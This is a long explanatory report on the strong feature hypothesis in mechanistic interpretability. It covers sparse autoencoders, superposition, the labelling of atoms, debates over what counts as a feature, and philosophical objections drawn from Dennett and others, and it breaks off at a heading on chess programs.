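# The strong feature hypothesis, and whether features of neural networks can be defined without human interpretation

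## Background: neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Its designers choose the training procedure, but the training sets the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of a trained network to work out how it produces its outputs. Many of them assume that a network's internal activity divides into parts, called features, and that a person can understand each one in isolation. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes the most ambitious form of this assumption, in which a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely. Whether that is true depends on facts about networks and on what "feature" means, which researchers do not agree on.

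### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations. A list of d numbers specifies a point in a d-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. The layer's activation space contains every value the list could take, and in large models it has thousands of dimensions.

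The most obvious unit to study is a single entry in the list. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "neuron" for one unit in the middle of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP is a block that recurs in every layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models. The neuron's output is one number, produced by a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, and this function gives the individual entries a special status.

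In other places the entries have no such status. The residual stream, for example, is a running total to which each block of the transformer adds its output, and no operation there singles out one coordinate over another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) illustrate the general point with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. If every list is multiplied by some invertible matrix and the next set of weights undoes the multiplication, the model behaves exactly as before. Every coordinate now holds a different value, however, so it would make little sense to ask what one of them means.

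For this reason researchers often look at directions instead. A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern across all the entries, for instance "much of the first number and somewhat less of the second". A single neuron is a special case, a direction that lies along one axis. To say that a network represents something as a direction is to say that the activations move along that direction when the thing is present, and move further the more strongly it is present. If several things are present at once, their contributions add up:

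h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the list of activations, each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature for the given input.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative. The direction for "French text" is (0.8, 0.6), and the direction for "legal text" is (−0.6, 0.8). A French contract might have French at strength 2 and legal at strength 1. The activations are then 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.0, 2.0). We can recover the strength of French by multiplying the activations by the French direction entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 1.0 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.6 = 2.0. The same calculation with the legal direction gives 1.0. Both values are exact because the two directions are perpendicular.

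Elhage and colleagues stress that the claim of linearity covers only the map from the strengths of the features to the activations. The strengths themselves need not be linear functions of the input. Whether a text is French, for example, is a complicated function of its letters, and the network may need many layers to compute it.

### Mixed neurons and superposition

In the example, the second neuron has a positive value for both a French poem and an English contract. Someone who studied only that neuron would find that it responds to two unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have found them in many real networks. A well-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

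The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than the space has dimensions. If we add a third feature, "recipe", to the two-neuron layer with the direction (1, 0), it cannot be perpendicular to both of the others. An English text that activates the recipe feature at strength 1 now produces a reading of 0.8 for French, although it contains no French. Elhage and colleagues call this false signal interference. It is severe in two dimensions, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, any two of which overlap only slightly. Interference is also limited because most features are absent from most inputs, so few are active together, and because a nonlinear function can cut small false readings to zero. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that store features this way. If a large model has many more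 features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features.

Mixed neurons do not imply superposition. With French and legal text alone, the invented layer had two features in two dimensions and no superposition, but it still had a mixed neuron. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation of mixed neurons from superposition, the hypothesis that would explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), likewise treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

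In October 2026, Cammarata directly challenged this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the classic cases. In this interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline, and fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it. Cammarata also estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

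Two figures illustrate Nanda's complaint. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported. The network has not changed, and the tools have improved a great deal, but the count also depends on what the person counting accepts as one meaning. Cammarata acknowledges this about the percentages in his own essay.

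*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example where that choice determines whether a neuron counts as representing one concept or several. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, which is to make the token "John" more likely. Judging neurons by what they add to the output, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges and colleagues, who work along similar lines, accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, but they also point out that whether a neuron is judged polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept.

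### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, researchers need a way to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the activations of the network being studied. The SAE's middle layer is wider than its input, often several times wider, but only a few of the units in that layer may be active at once. An ordinary autoencoder instead has a narrow middle layer, so it learns to compress its input.

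Training starts from a large collection of activations, which researchers record at one place in the model while it processes ordinary text. For each list of activations h, the encoder computes a second, longer list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z is the sparse code, in which most entries are zero for any one token.

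The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the code:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

This is the same weighted sum as before, except that the directions are now learned. Each direction d is called an atom and serves as a unit whether or not it has a meaning. The m atoms together form the dictionary. If a layer has 4,000 numbers and the dictionary is eight times as wide, m is 32,000.

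Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together so as to make the following loss small, on average over the whole collection:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalises the total size of the code, and researchers choose the number λ to set how much accuracy they will give up for sparsity. They would prefer to penalise the number of active atoms directly, but Barez and colleagues explain that this count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the training procedure can't use it to adjust the network. The atoms normally have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the atoms to match.

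The French contract shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions for French, legal text and recipes. The codes (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2.5, 2.5) both rebuild the activations (1.0, 2.0) exactly, using two atoms each. The first code describes the contract as French and legal, while the second describes it as strongly legal and strongly a recipe. The penalty is 3λ for the first code and 5λ for the second, so the loss is lower for the first. A popular variant, the Top-k autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code. With k = 2, its loss would be the same for both descriptions of this contract, and only the rest of the training data could make the loss lower for one dictionary and encoder than for another.

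The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few parts. Whether those parts will also make sense to people is a separate hypothesis, which researchers have to test after training. Sparse descriptions can also be found without an autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

### How atoms get their labels

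The atoms of a trained autoencoder have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. A person can do this for a few hundred atoms but hardly for a million, so language models now do most of the labelling. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the 40 passages that activated each atom most strongly, with 32 tokens of context around the peak, and had it write an explanation. To score the explanation, a model received it along with 100 further passages, half of which activated the atom, and had to predict which ones did. Labelling and scoring 540 atoms cost about $50, of which $45 was for scoring.

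The label depends on details of the procedure. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also includes ten texts that don't activate the atom, because a label that fits the activating texts may fit many others. It instructs the labelling model to consider the words before the marked tokens as well, since an atom may respond to a pattern that began earlier.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests an atom without using a written label. It shows a language model five passages, four that activate the atom and one that does not, and asks it to pick the odd one out. Success suggests that the four have something recognisable in common, even if nobody has put it into words. But the language model was itself trained largely on human writing, and the test could not distinguish pure noise from a regularity that neither people nor such models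 can spot.

According to *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a good score shows that the description predicts when the atom is active on new text, but not that the atom plays the corresponding part in the model's computation. The paper cites work in which automatic labels scored highly even on random structure.

### Two senses of "feature"

So far, this report has used "feature" for both a direction in activation space and a property such as being in French. The literature also uses the word for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, collects examples from well-known papers. In one paper, features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network, and the same paper mentions "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. The essay recommends a distinction that philosophers already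 use for minds and brains. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the information is about, such as a curve, a dog's head or the French language.

An example from the survey by Barez and colleagues shows how using "feature" for both a property and an atom causes trouble. An autoencoder may learn an atom that is active on words beginning with S, which researchers will call the "starts with S" feature. Yet the atom can be inactive on the word "short" because a more specific atom for "short" is active instead. Since "short" still begins with S, someone who uses one word for both the property and the atom will have to say that the feature is both present and absent. They may also conclude that the model has failed to register the first letter, but one inactive atom is not enough to show that.

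Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the distinction also separates two lines of research. One is about which contents a model represents, for instance whether a language model has information about causes in the world or only about which words tend to occur together. The other is about which vehicles carry those contents, whether single neurons, directions or something more complicated.

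The strong feature hypothesis holds that the vehicles are directions and that each has a content a person can grasp. The units researchers get by dividing up a network are vehicles, and it is an open question whether each has a content for which people have a concept. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts with no natural human description, and they treat interpretability as a property that only some concepts have. But a page later they apply the term "feature" to representations of "a human-interpretable concept". For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is a subspace, a flat region of activation space such as a line or a plane through the origin, and further evidence is needed to show whether it means anything to anyone.

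Suppose an autoencoder learns an atom that improves the reconstruction and affects the model's output, but that no person or labelling model can describe. Whether this atom is a feature depends on whether features must, by definition, be understandable to people. On the usage that requires this, the autoencoder has not found a feature, while on the other it has found one that people do not understand.

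## The strong feature hypothesis and the case for it

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team analysed the hypothesis in August 2024 in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith argued that researchers often state the linear representation hypothesis in one vague sentence that can mean two very different things. In the weak form, some or many of the features that a network uses are directions in activation space, while in the strong form, all or at least the vast majority are.

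Neither form requires people to be able to understand the atoms, so Smith adds a separate claim, the monosemanticity assumption, that each atom stands for one thing a human can understand in isolation. The strong feature hypothesis combines this assumption with the strong form, and together they imply that a catalogue of labelled atoms could describe a model completely.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines the strong form as a claim about all features, so a single counterexample refutes it, while Smith's wording allows a few exceptions. Definitions of "linear" also differ. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the toy models of superposition, separated the claim that each feature has one dimension from the claim that features add together and scale with their intensity. He considered the second claim more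 important, because most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions but would have to start again if features did not add together. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### Linearity and interpretability are separate claims

A network can have either property without the other, so there are four combinations. The invented layer with directions for French and legal text is both linear and interpretable. If a whole network were like this, the strong feature hypothesis would be true of it. Someone with the full list of labels could trace how the network processes a contract by noting which atoms were active in each layer and how they affected one another.

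Smith suggests a loop counter, like those in computer programs, as an example of how a network could be linear but not interpretable. A network might repeat some internal step several times and store the number of repetitions left as the strength of one direction. That direction would have a definite function but wouldn't correspond to anything in the text. Someone who collected the passages that activate it would probably find no common theme, and would need to understand the procedure to make sense of the counter.

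The reverse case is a network whose features people understand but which does not store them as directions. Elhage and colleagues give a formula that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean "round down", and Z is a whole number that sets how finely the formula records x. Suppose x is how formal a text is, y is how positive it is, and Z is 10. A text with x = 0.37 and y = 0.52 gives t = (3 + 0.52) / 10 = 0.352. The first decimal place holds formality, rounded down to a tenth, and the remaining places hold positivity. Both properties are easy to understand, but neither has its own direction. If t rises slightly, from 0.352 to 0.402, formality rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and positivity drops from 0.52 to 0.02.

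A network can also lack both properties. Suppose x and y are intermediate quantities in a prediction of how a protein folds, and chemists have no concept for either. The network packs them in the same way, but now nobody could say what the packed numbers mean.

These categories depend on what counts as a feature, as Elhage and colleagues point out about linearity in general. If t itself counted as the feature, the packed network would be linear, since it stores t as a single number along one axis. But t has no sensible description, so the same network would move from "interpretable but not linear" to "linear but not interpretable", although nothing inside it had changed.

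The two properties are also hard to separate by experiment. A commenter on Smith's essay said that existing techniques probably can't distinguish a network without linear features from one whose linear features people can't interpret. Smith agreed that linearity is hard to test on its own. Researchers commonly rank atoms by how well people can interpret them, which tests both claims at once. An atom with a low score may be an artefact of the autoencoder or a real part of the computation that nobody understands.

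### Why linear layers favour directions

The theoretical case starts from how a typical layer works. It multiplies its input by a table of weights, which accounts for most of the arithmetic, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. In the two-neuron example, a neuron in the next layer that should respond to French text needs only the weights 0.8 and 0.6 to obtain the strength of French in one step. If the network had packed that strength into a decimal place, it would first have to unpack it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that packing and unpacking two numbers would take about 36 neurons even in a crude version with Z = 3. They also expect such a scheme to be hard to learn, because the formula contains sudden jumps that a network can only approximate with very steep slopes.

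Layers also produce directions easily. A neuron's output is larger the better the input matches the pattern in its weights, so it already measures how strongly that pattern is present. Directions may also help a network generalise. If French text always adds the same direction to the activations, what later layers learn about French from poems will also apply to contracts.

Other researchers have made arguments about training and capacity. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, leads to linear encodings in a simplified part of next-token prediction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions that transformers regularly rescale their activations, which may favour encoding features as directions because rescaling changes the length of a list of activations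 more than its direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer must read each feature linearly.

Together, these arguments make it plausible that a network will use directions to represent information that the next layer has to read immediately. They are weaker for information that the network could unpack gradually, over several layers. They also apply equally to a loop counter and to French text, so they do not support the monosemanticity assumption.

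The best-known argument for understandable parts is about what researchers need. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network's activations to a computer program's memory. A program may have far too many possible inputs to check, but an engineer can still work out what it does because its memory divides into variables that can be understood separately. Olah concludes that mechanistic interpretability has to divide activations in a similar way. This is a good reason to look for such a division, but it is not evidence that one exists.

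### The 2022 toy-model experiment

*Toy Models of Superposition* gave the hypothesis a concrete model. Elhage and colleagues imagined a large network in which each neuron represents exactly one feature, and tested whether a smaller network could store the larger one's activations. In one version, the smaller network had 5 dimensions in which to store 20 features.

The researchers generated the data artificially. Each input x is a list of 20 numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with the value 0, with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity: at S = 0 every feature is always present, and at S = 0.99 each is present once in a hundred inputs. The model compresses the list and tries to restore it:

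h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with 5 rows and 20 columns, and each column is the direction of one feature in the five-dimensional space. The second line measures how far h points along each of the 20 directions, adds a learned offset b, and replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the error

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over all features and inputs. The number Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and each feature counts 0.7 times as much as the one before it.

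When all features are always present, the model gives each of the five most important features a direction perpendicular to the others and ignores the remaining fifteen, outputting an average value for them. As sparsity rises, the model stores more features in directions that overlap. At first, these features form pairs that point in opposite directions, starting with the less important features. At high sparsity, every stored feature overlaps with others. A comparison model without the ReLU never stores more than five features at any level of sparsity.

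The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why sparsity and the ReLU matter. Let the first feature have the direction +1 and the second −1, with no offset. If only the first is present, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so the model reconstructs the input exactly. If only the second is present, the same thing happens with the signs reversed. If both are present, at 0.8 and 0.6, then h = 0.2 and the model wrongly outputs 0.2 and 0. At S = 0.99 this happens in one input out of 10,000. A model that used the dimension only for the first feature would get the second wrong each time it appeared, which is once in a hundred inputs. Without the ReLU, the false reading of −0.8 would remain, and sharing the dimension would have no advantage.

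Elhage and colleagues found much the same pattern with 80 features and 20 dimensions, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results. Another experiment tested whether a network can also calculate with overlapping features. The network had 40 neurons and had to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. The obvious method uses two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative, so it would need 200. When the numbers were sparse enough, the network computed the absolute values of more than 40 of them, with some error.

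Elhage and colleagues conjectured from these results that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. In the larger network, every feature would have its own neuron. The neurons we observe would respond to a mix of features only because training has squeezed that network into a smaller space. If this is right, the feature catalogue should list the larger network's neurons. To find them, researchers would need to undo the compression, which a sparse autoencoder attempts to do.

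The experiment shows that a network can benefit from storing more quantities than it has dimensions, if its task involves many sparse quantities and it stores them linearly. It can't show that real networks have such features, because the experimenters supplied them. They built the data from 20 separate, sparse quantities and trained the model to restore exactly those. The first line of the model, h = Wx, also forces it to store each quantity as a direction, so it could not have used a packed code like the one above. The quantities had no meaning, so the results are not evidence about whether people would understand such features.

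Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their main evidence for a connection between the toy models and real networks was that the toy models reproduced known facts about mixed neurons. For example, later layers of InceptionV1 have more mixed neurons, which would make sense if later layers deal with rarer things. Cammarata's reinterpretation of the classic mixed neurons, if correct, weakens this evidence.

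### What autoencoders and steering added

The toy models also suggested a test. If language models store sparse features as directions, a method that looks for sparse combinations of directions should find some that make sense. In 2023 two teams reported finding them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which otherwise argues for features with several dimensions, credits both teams with breaking activations down into more linear features than the activations have dimensions. By mid-2024 Anthropic had scaled the method up to an autoencoder with 34 million atoms. Anthropic reported 13 million features from this line of work, including some for individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco.

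Steering experiments showed that some directions also affect behaviour. To steer a model, researchers add a direction to its activations, or remove it, as the model runs. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened an atom for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Another team found a direction that could make models refuse requests more or less often. In the discussion of the essay, Smith cited both cases as examples of the main reason to believe in linear representations.

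These results strongly support the weak form of the hypothesis, but they give much less support to the strong form. An autoencoder can only describe activations as a sum of directions, so it will return a list of directions whether or not the network works that way. The evidence is that many of these directions have a recognisable meaning and affect the output. This supports a claim about many features, but leaves open how to explain the directions that nobody can label and the parts of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes that evidence that one feature is linear does not justify the claim that another is.

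A person may also understand roughly what an atom is about and still be wrong about when it is active. Anthropic had a language model search 160,000 short text samples for concepts that researchers had associated with certain atoms, then checked whether the atoms were active where the concepts appeared. For the three concepts with enough data, the labels did not describe the atoms perfectly. The researchers found some evidence that several atoms together covered one broad topic, but they were unsure whether this fully explained the mismatches.

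Steering has a similar limit. If steering along a direction changes how often a model refuses, the model evidently responds to that direction. But Barez and colleagues explain that refusal may involve several layers and components, and that the direction need not be the only or complete representation of it. A commenter on Smith's essay had tested steering on a large scale, found that many concepts did not steer well, and took this as weak evidence against the strong form. The evidence does seem weak, since the directions tested may have been the wrong ones for those concepts.

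### Did anyone hold the strong form?

Smith conceded that many researchers probably had more nuanced views, but denied that the strong feature hypothesis was a straw man. People can rely on an assumption they would reject if someone spelled it out, and Smith found this one in the field's methods and plans. For example, researchers who judge an autoencoder by the share of its atoms they can interpret assume that the right atoms are interpretable, and those who propose to make models safe by checking every feature assume that the features cover everything that matters. Smith also reproduced a July 2024 image credited to Olah and colleagues, and could read it only as a statement of the hypothesis.

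Olah argued that month that Anthropic's autoencoder had missed at least a hundred times as many features as it had found. It had found atoms for neighbourhoods of San Francisco but not for the small coffee shops and street intersections that Claude can answer questions about, and each neighbourhood has perhaps a hundred such places. The inference works only if a model that knows about a coffee shop must have a feature for it. Smith observed that the strong form implies this, and questioned whether a model has to store knowledge that way.

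The same researchers were much more careful when they wrote about definitions. In 2022 Olah objected to defining features as properties people can articulate, because this would exclude features that humans do not understand. Elhage and colleagues agreed, citing a chemical structure that the protein-folding system AlphaFold might discover before any chemist did. They called linearity "widespread", which is weaker than universal. In 2024 Olah was "not at all confident" that any of the proposed definitions would last. But Elhage and colleagues also supposed that the decomposition of representations into "independently understandable features" was widespread, which comes close to the monosemanticity assumption.

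Leading researchers seem to have relied on something close to the strong feature hypothesis in some of their arguments and plans, without asserting it as an established fact. Smith's criticism is therefore relevant to the research programme even if few researchers would have defended the hypothesis in full.

Recent assessments reject the strong form of linearity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, although the version it rejects also requires the directions to be universal and cleanly separated. The survey by Barez and colleagues counts the successes of autoencoders and steering as support for the weak form, but also cites many nonlinear representations. It concludes that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings and not a universal law.

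A single counterexample refutes a claim about all features. Smith's claim about "the vast majority" of features is harder to refute, because someone would have to estimate what share of a network's features are exceptions. Elhage and colleagues could count the features in their toy models because they had put them there. No one has a list of the features in a real network, and researchers would have to agree on what counts as a feature before they could make one.

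## Objections: unclear concepts, internal variables and tacit knowledge

A list of a network's features would need a rule for where one concept ends and the next begins, and Smith doubts that such a rule exists. This is one of several objections in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Some concern the labels researchers give to atoms, and others the assumption that each piece of a network's knowledge requires an atom.

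### Is "dog" one concept?

"Dog" seems like a simple concept, and an autoencoder might well learn an atom for it, but we could also treat "dog" as a collection of breeds. If a network has one direction for dogs and another for greyhounds, it is unclear whether both are simple or whether the second is a variation of the first that a catalogue should not count separately. Smith asks whether any English word has a single meaning in the required sense, and is reluctant to accept that the world divides naturally into simple concepts.

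The problem is also practical, because the size of an autoencoder's dictionary affects how finely it divides things. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes using six directions, one for each of three colours (red, blue and green) and one for each of three shapes (circle, triangle and square). An autoencoder could learn these six as its atoms. If its dictionary has room, it could instead learn nine atoms, one for each combination, such as "red circle".

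Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the usual training loss is lower for the one with nine atoms. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and every picture activates one colour and one shape at strength 1. With six atoms, the code for a red circle has two entries of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single "red circle" atom of length 1 must be active at strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary with no atom for "red", even though the network stores colour and shape separately. Ranking the atoms by how well people understand them would not reveal the mistake, because "red circle" is easy to understand.

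Smith credits Leo Gao, who had recently published work on autoencoders with OpenAI, with pointing out that a wide enough autoencoder could learn one atom for every item in its training data. This would tell researchers nothing about the network. Smith compares the result to the number system of Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character with a perfect memory who cannot form abstractions. Funes gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and does not see why this defeats the purpose of a number system.

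A defender of the strong feature hypothesis can answer part of this. The monosemanticity assumption requires that people can understand each atom, and people understand both "dog" and "greyhound". Smith also accepts that an atom can come closer to a single meaning than a neuron does, even if no concept is simple in an absolute sense. The objection is stronger against the idea of a complete catalogue. If six atoms and nine atoms both describe the coloured shapes in understandable terms, we cannot tell from the labels alone how many features there are. Olah's estimate of how many features Anthropic's autoencoder had missed has no definite meaning without a rule for counting them.

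Smith also appeals to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that the contents of minds are too complex for simple descriptions. Much of deep learning's success came from systems with little built-in structure, which overtook systems that experts had designed around human concepts. This argument is weaker than the one about coloured shapes, because Sutton's lesson is about how to build AI systems, and a network that starts with little structure may still develop structure that people recognise. Smith concedes that Sutton's attitude is "a bit defeatist".

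### Variables with no counterpart in the text

Smith's loop counter, which stores how many repetitions of an internal step remain, could also get a misleading label. Suppose the network repeats the step more often for complicated sentences. The passages that activate the counter most strongly might then include a legal clause, a line of code and a riddle, and a labelling model might label the atom "complex text". That label might predict the atom's activity on new passages fairly well without revealing that the atom counts anything. Shone and Dunlap's approach of judging a neuron by what it adds to the output would not help either, because the counter only affects how long another computation continues.

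Smith mentions an apparent exception, an atom for "the nth item in a list", and believes researchers have observed one. But a model writes a list over many tokens, so the position in the list is a property of the text so far, and researchers can discover it by looking at the text. The loop counter, however, would exist only while the model processes a single token.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss another possible case. Suppose a text mentions a red box that contains a key and a blue box that contains a coin. If the network only added up directions for "red", "blue", "key" and "coin", the sum would not show which object was in which box. One proposed solution is for the network to attach one tag, called an ID vector, to both "red box" and "key", and a different tag to both "blue box" and "coin". It can then find the contents of the red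 box by looking for the object with the matching tag. The tags are arbitrary, so their values have nothing to do with the boxes or their contents.

Wattenberg and Viégas warn that such a mechanism may lead to "features" with no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs, processing or outputs. This seems slightly too strong, since anyone who understood the scheme could explain what the tags are for, although nobody could say what a particular tag meant on its own.

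The same is true of the loop counter. The example contradicts only the claim that people can understand each atom in isolation. It does not show that parts of a network are beyond human understanding, since programmers understand loop counters. The objection is serious for research practice, because someone who discards every atom without a recognisable theme may be discarding working parts of the computation. How much they would lose depends on how common such variables are. Smith's counter is hypothetical, but Smith sees no reason why language models should lack such variables, unless a single pass through a transformer can only carry out shallow computations.

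### Meaning that depends on use

Researchers usually give an atom one label for all contexts. Smith, paraphrasing Ludwig Wittgenstein, objects that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may differ between contexts.

Smith found an example while studying how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles relative clauses. After "The keys that the man holds", the next word should be "are", not "is". To predict this, a model needs the information that the subject is plural, even though the singular noun "man" is closer. Smith found atoms that seemed to carry this information, but the passages that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset often suggested a more specific role. Smith does not think this makes the more specific description the true one. In the circuit that chooses the verb, such an atom indicates whether the subject is singular or plural, whatever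 it does in other contexts.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe how the opposite could happen, with several atoms for one concept. Suppose a layer copies information from each token to the next, and multiplies it by a table of weights A so that later layers can tell the copy from the original:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

Here tᵢ is the list of activations for token i before the layer, and t′ᵢ is the list afterwards. Suppose the direction v represents toxic language before the layer. Afterwards, the activations contain v if the current token is toxic and Av if the previous one was. An autoencoder would probably learn both directions, and researchers might label both "toxic language". Yet the two could affect the next word differently, so removing only Av might leave the model about as toxic as before.

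Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo vectors. They suggest that echo vectors may help explain why, in several studies, the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour was not the best one for changing it. They acknowledge that this analysis is speculative.

A more precise label would solve the problem in this case. One atom stands for "this token is toxic" and the other for "the previous token was toxic", and both descriptions are easy to understand. Finding a good label would be much harder for an atom that took part in hundreds of circuits and did something different in each.

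Defining meaning as use, however, raises a problem familiar from the philosophical debate about the language of thought, Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that thinking consists of operations on symbols in an internal language. Its defenders have to explain when two symbols count as the same, and the most popular answer is that they have the same role in the person's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the dilemma that follows. If every aspect of the role matters, any difference makes two symbols distinct, and it seems that no two people ever share one. If only some aspects matter, it is hard to find a principled way to choose them.

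The same dilemma arises for atoms. If every use of an atom counted toward its meaning, the meaning would change whenever further training altered any circuit that uses it, and two models could hardly ever share a feature. If only the important uses counted, researchers would have to decide which ones were important. Smith's argument is a good reason to distrust labels based only on the passages that activate an atom most strongly, but it does not provide a better rule for deciding what an atom means.

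### Dennett on explicit and tacit representation

A list of every atom, correctly labelled, would still be incomplete if a network could know something without having an atom for it. Smith's argument that this is possible comes from "Styles of Mental Representation", an essay the philosopher Daniel Dennett published in the early 1980s. Dennett distinguished three ways a system can represent something, which Spitzer (2016) explains with examples in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*.

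A system represents something explicitly if it contains a physical item, such as a sentence in a database, that stands for it and that the system can interpret and use. A system represents something implicitly if its explicit representations logically imply it. For instance, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A system represents knowledge tacitly if it behaves in accordance with that knowledge because of how it is built, although it contains no item that states or implies it.

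Dennett's example is a pocket calculator. If a calculator looked up sums in a table, the entries would be explicit representations. An ordinary calculator has no such table. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but not the rules of arithmetic. Engineers used these rules to design the circuits, which produce the right answers without looking up any rule.

Some philosophers would say that the calculator does not represent arithmetic. Spitzer disagrees, because the circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic and have the function of carrying it. Smith also prefers the broader use of "representation", but points out that little depends on the word. The strong feature hypothesis depends instead on whether a network can have an ability without an explicit variable for the relevant knowledge.

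Dennett gave a general argument that explicit representations are never enough. Suppose a chess program stores the rule that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side. The rule does nothing until some part of the program reads it, finds the knight and works out which squares it can reach. If that part also relied on a stored rule, another part would have to apply that rule, and so on. The series must end in machinery that works without reading a rule. But then a network might not need the stored rule at all, because a collection of circuits and rough shortcuts might move the knight correctly. Smith concludes that circuits may come first, and that features may sometimes be only a residue of what the circuits do.

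Defenders of explicit representation have long accepted the premise of this argument. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) explains that Fodor and his colleague Zenon Pylyshyn agreed that rules must ultimately end in hardwired processes. Fodor made the narrower claim that a thought must be explicit when it causes behaviour. Someone who believes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis could likewise treat the atoms as the data on which the network operates and the weights as the machinery. It would then not be surprising that some know-how exists only in the weights.

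However, that position undermines Olah's inference from Claude's knowledge of coffee shops to undiscovered features. If the weights can hold knowledge, Claude may have no coffee-shop atom to discover. It may answer a question about a particular shop by combining more general atoms with knowledge stored in the weights.

### Preferences in chess programs

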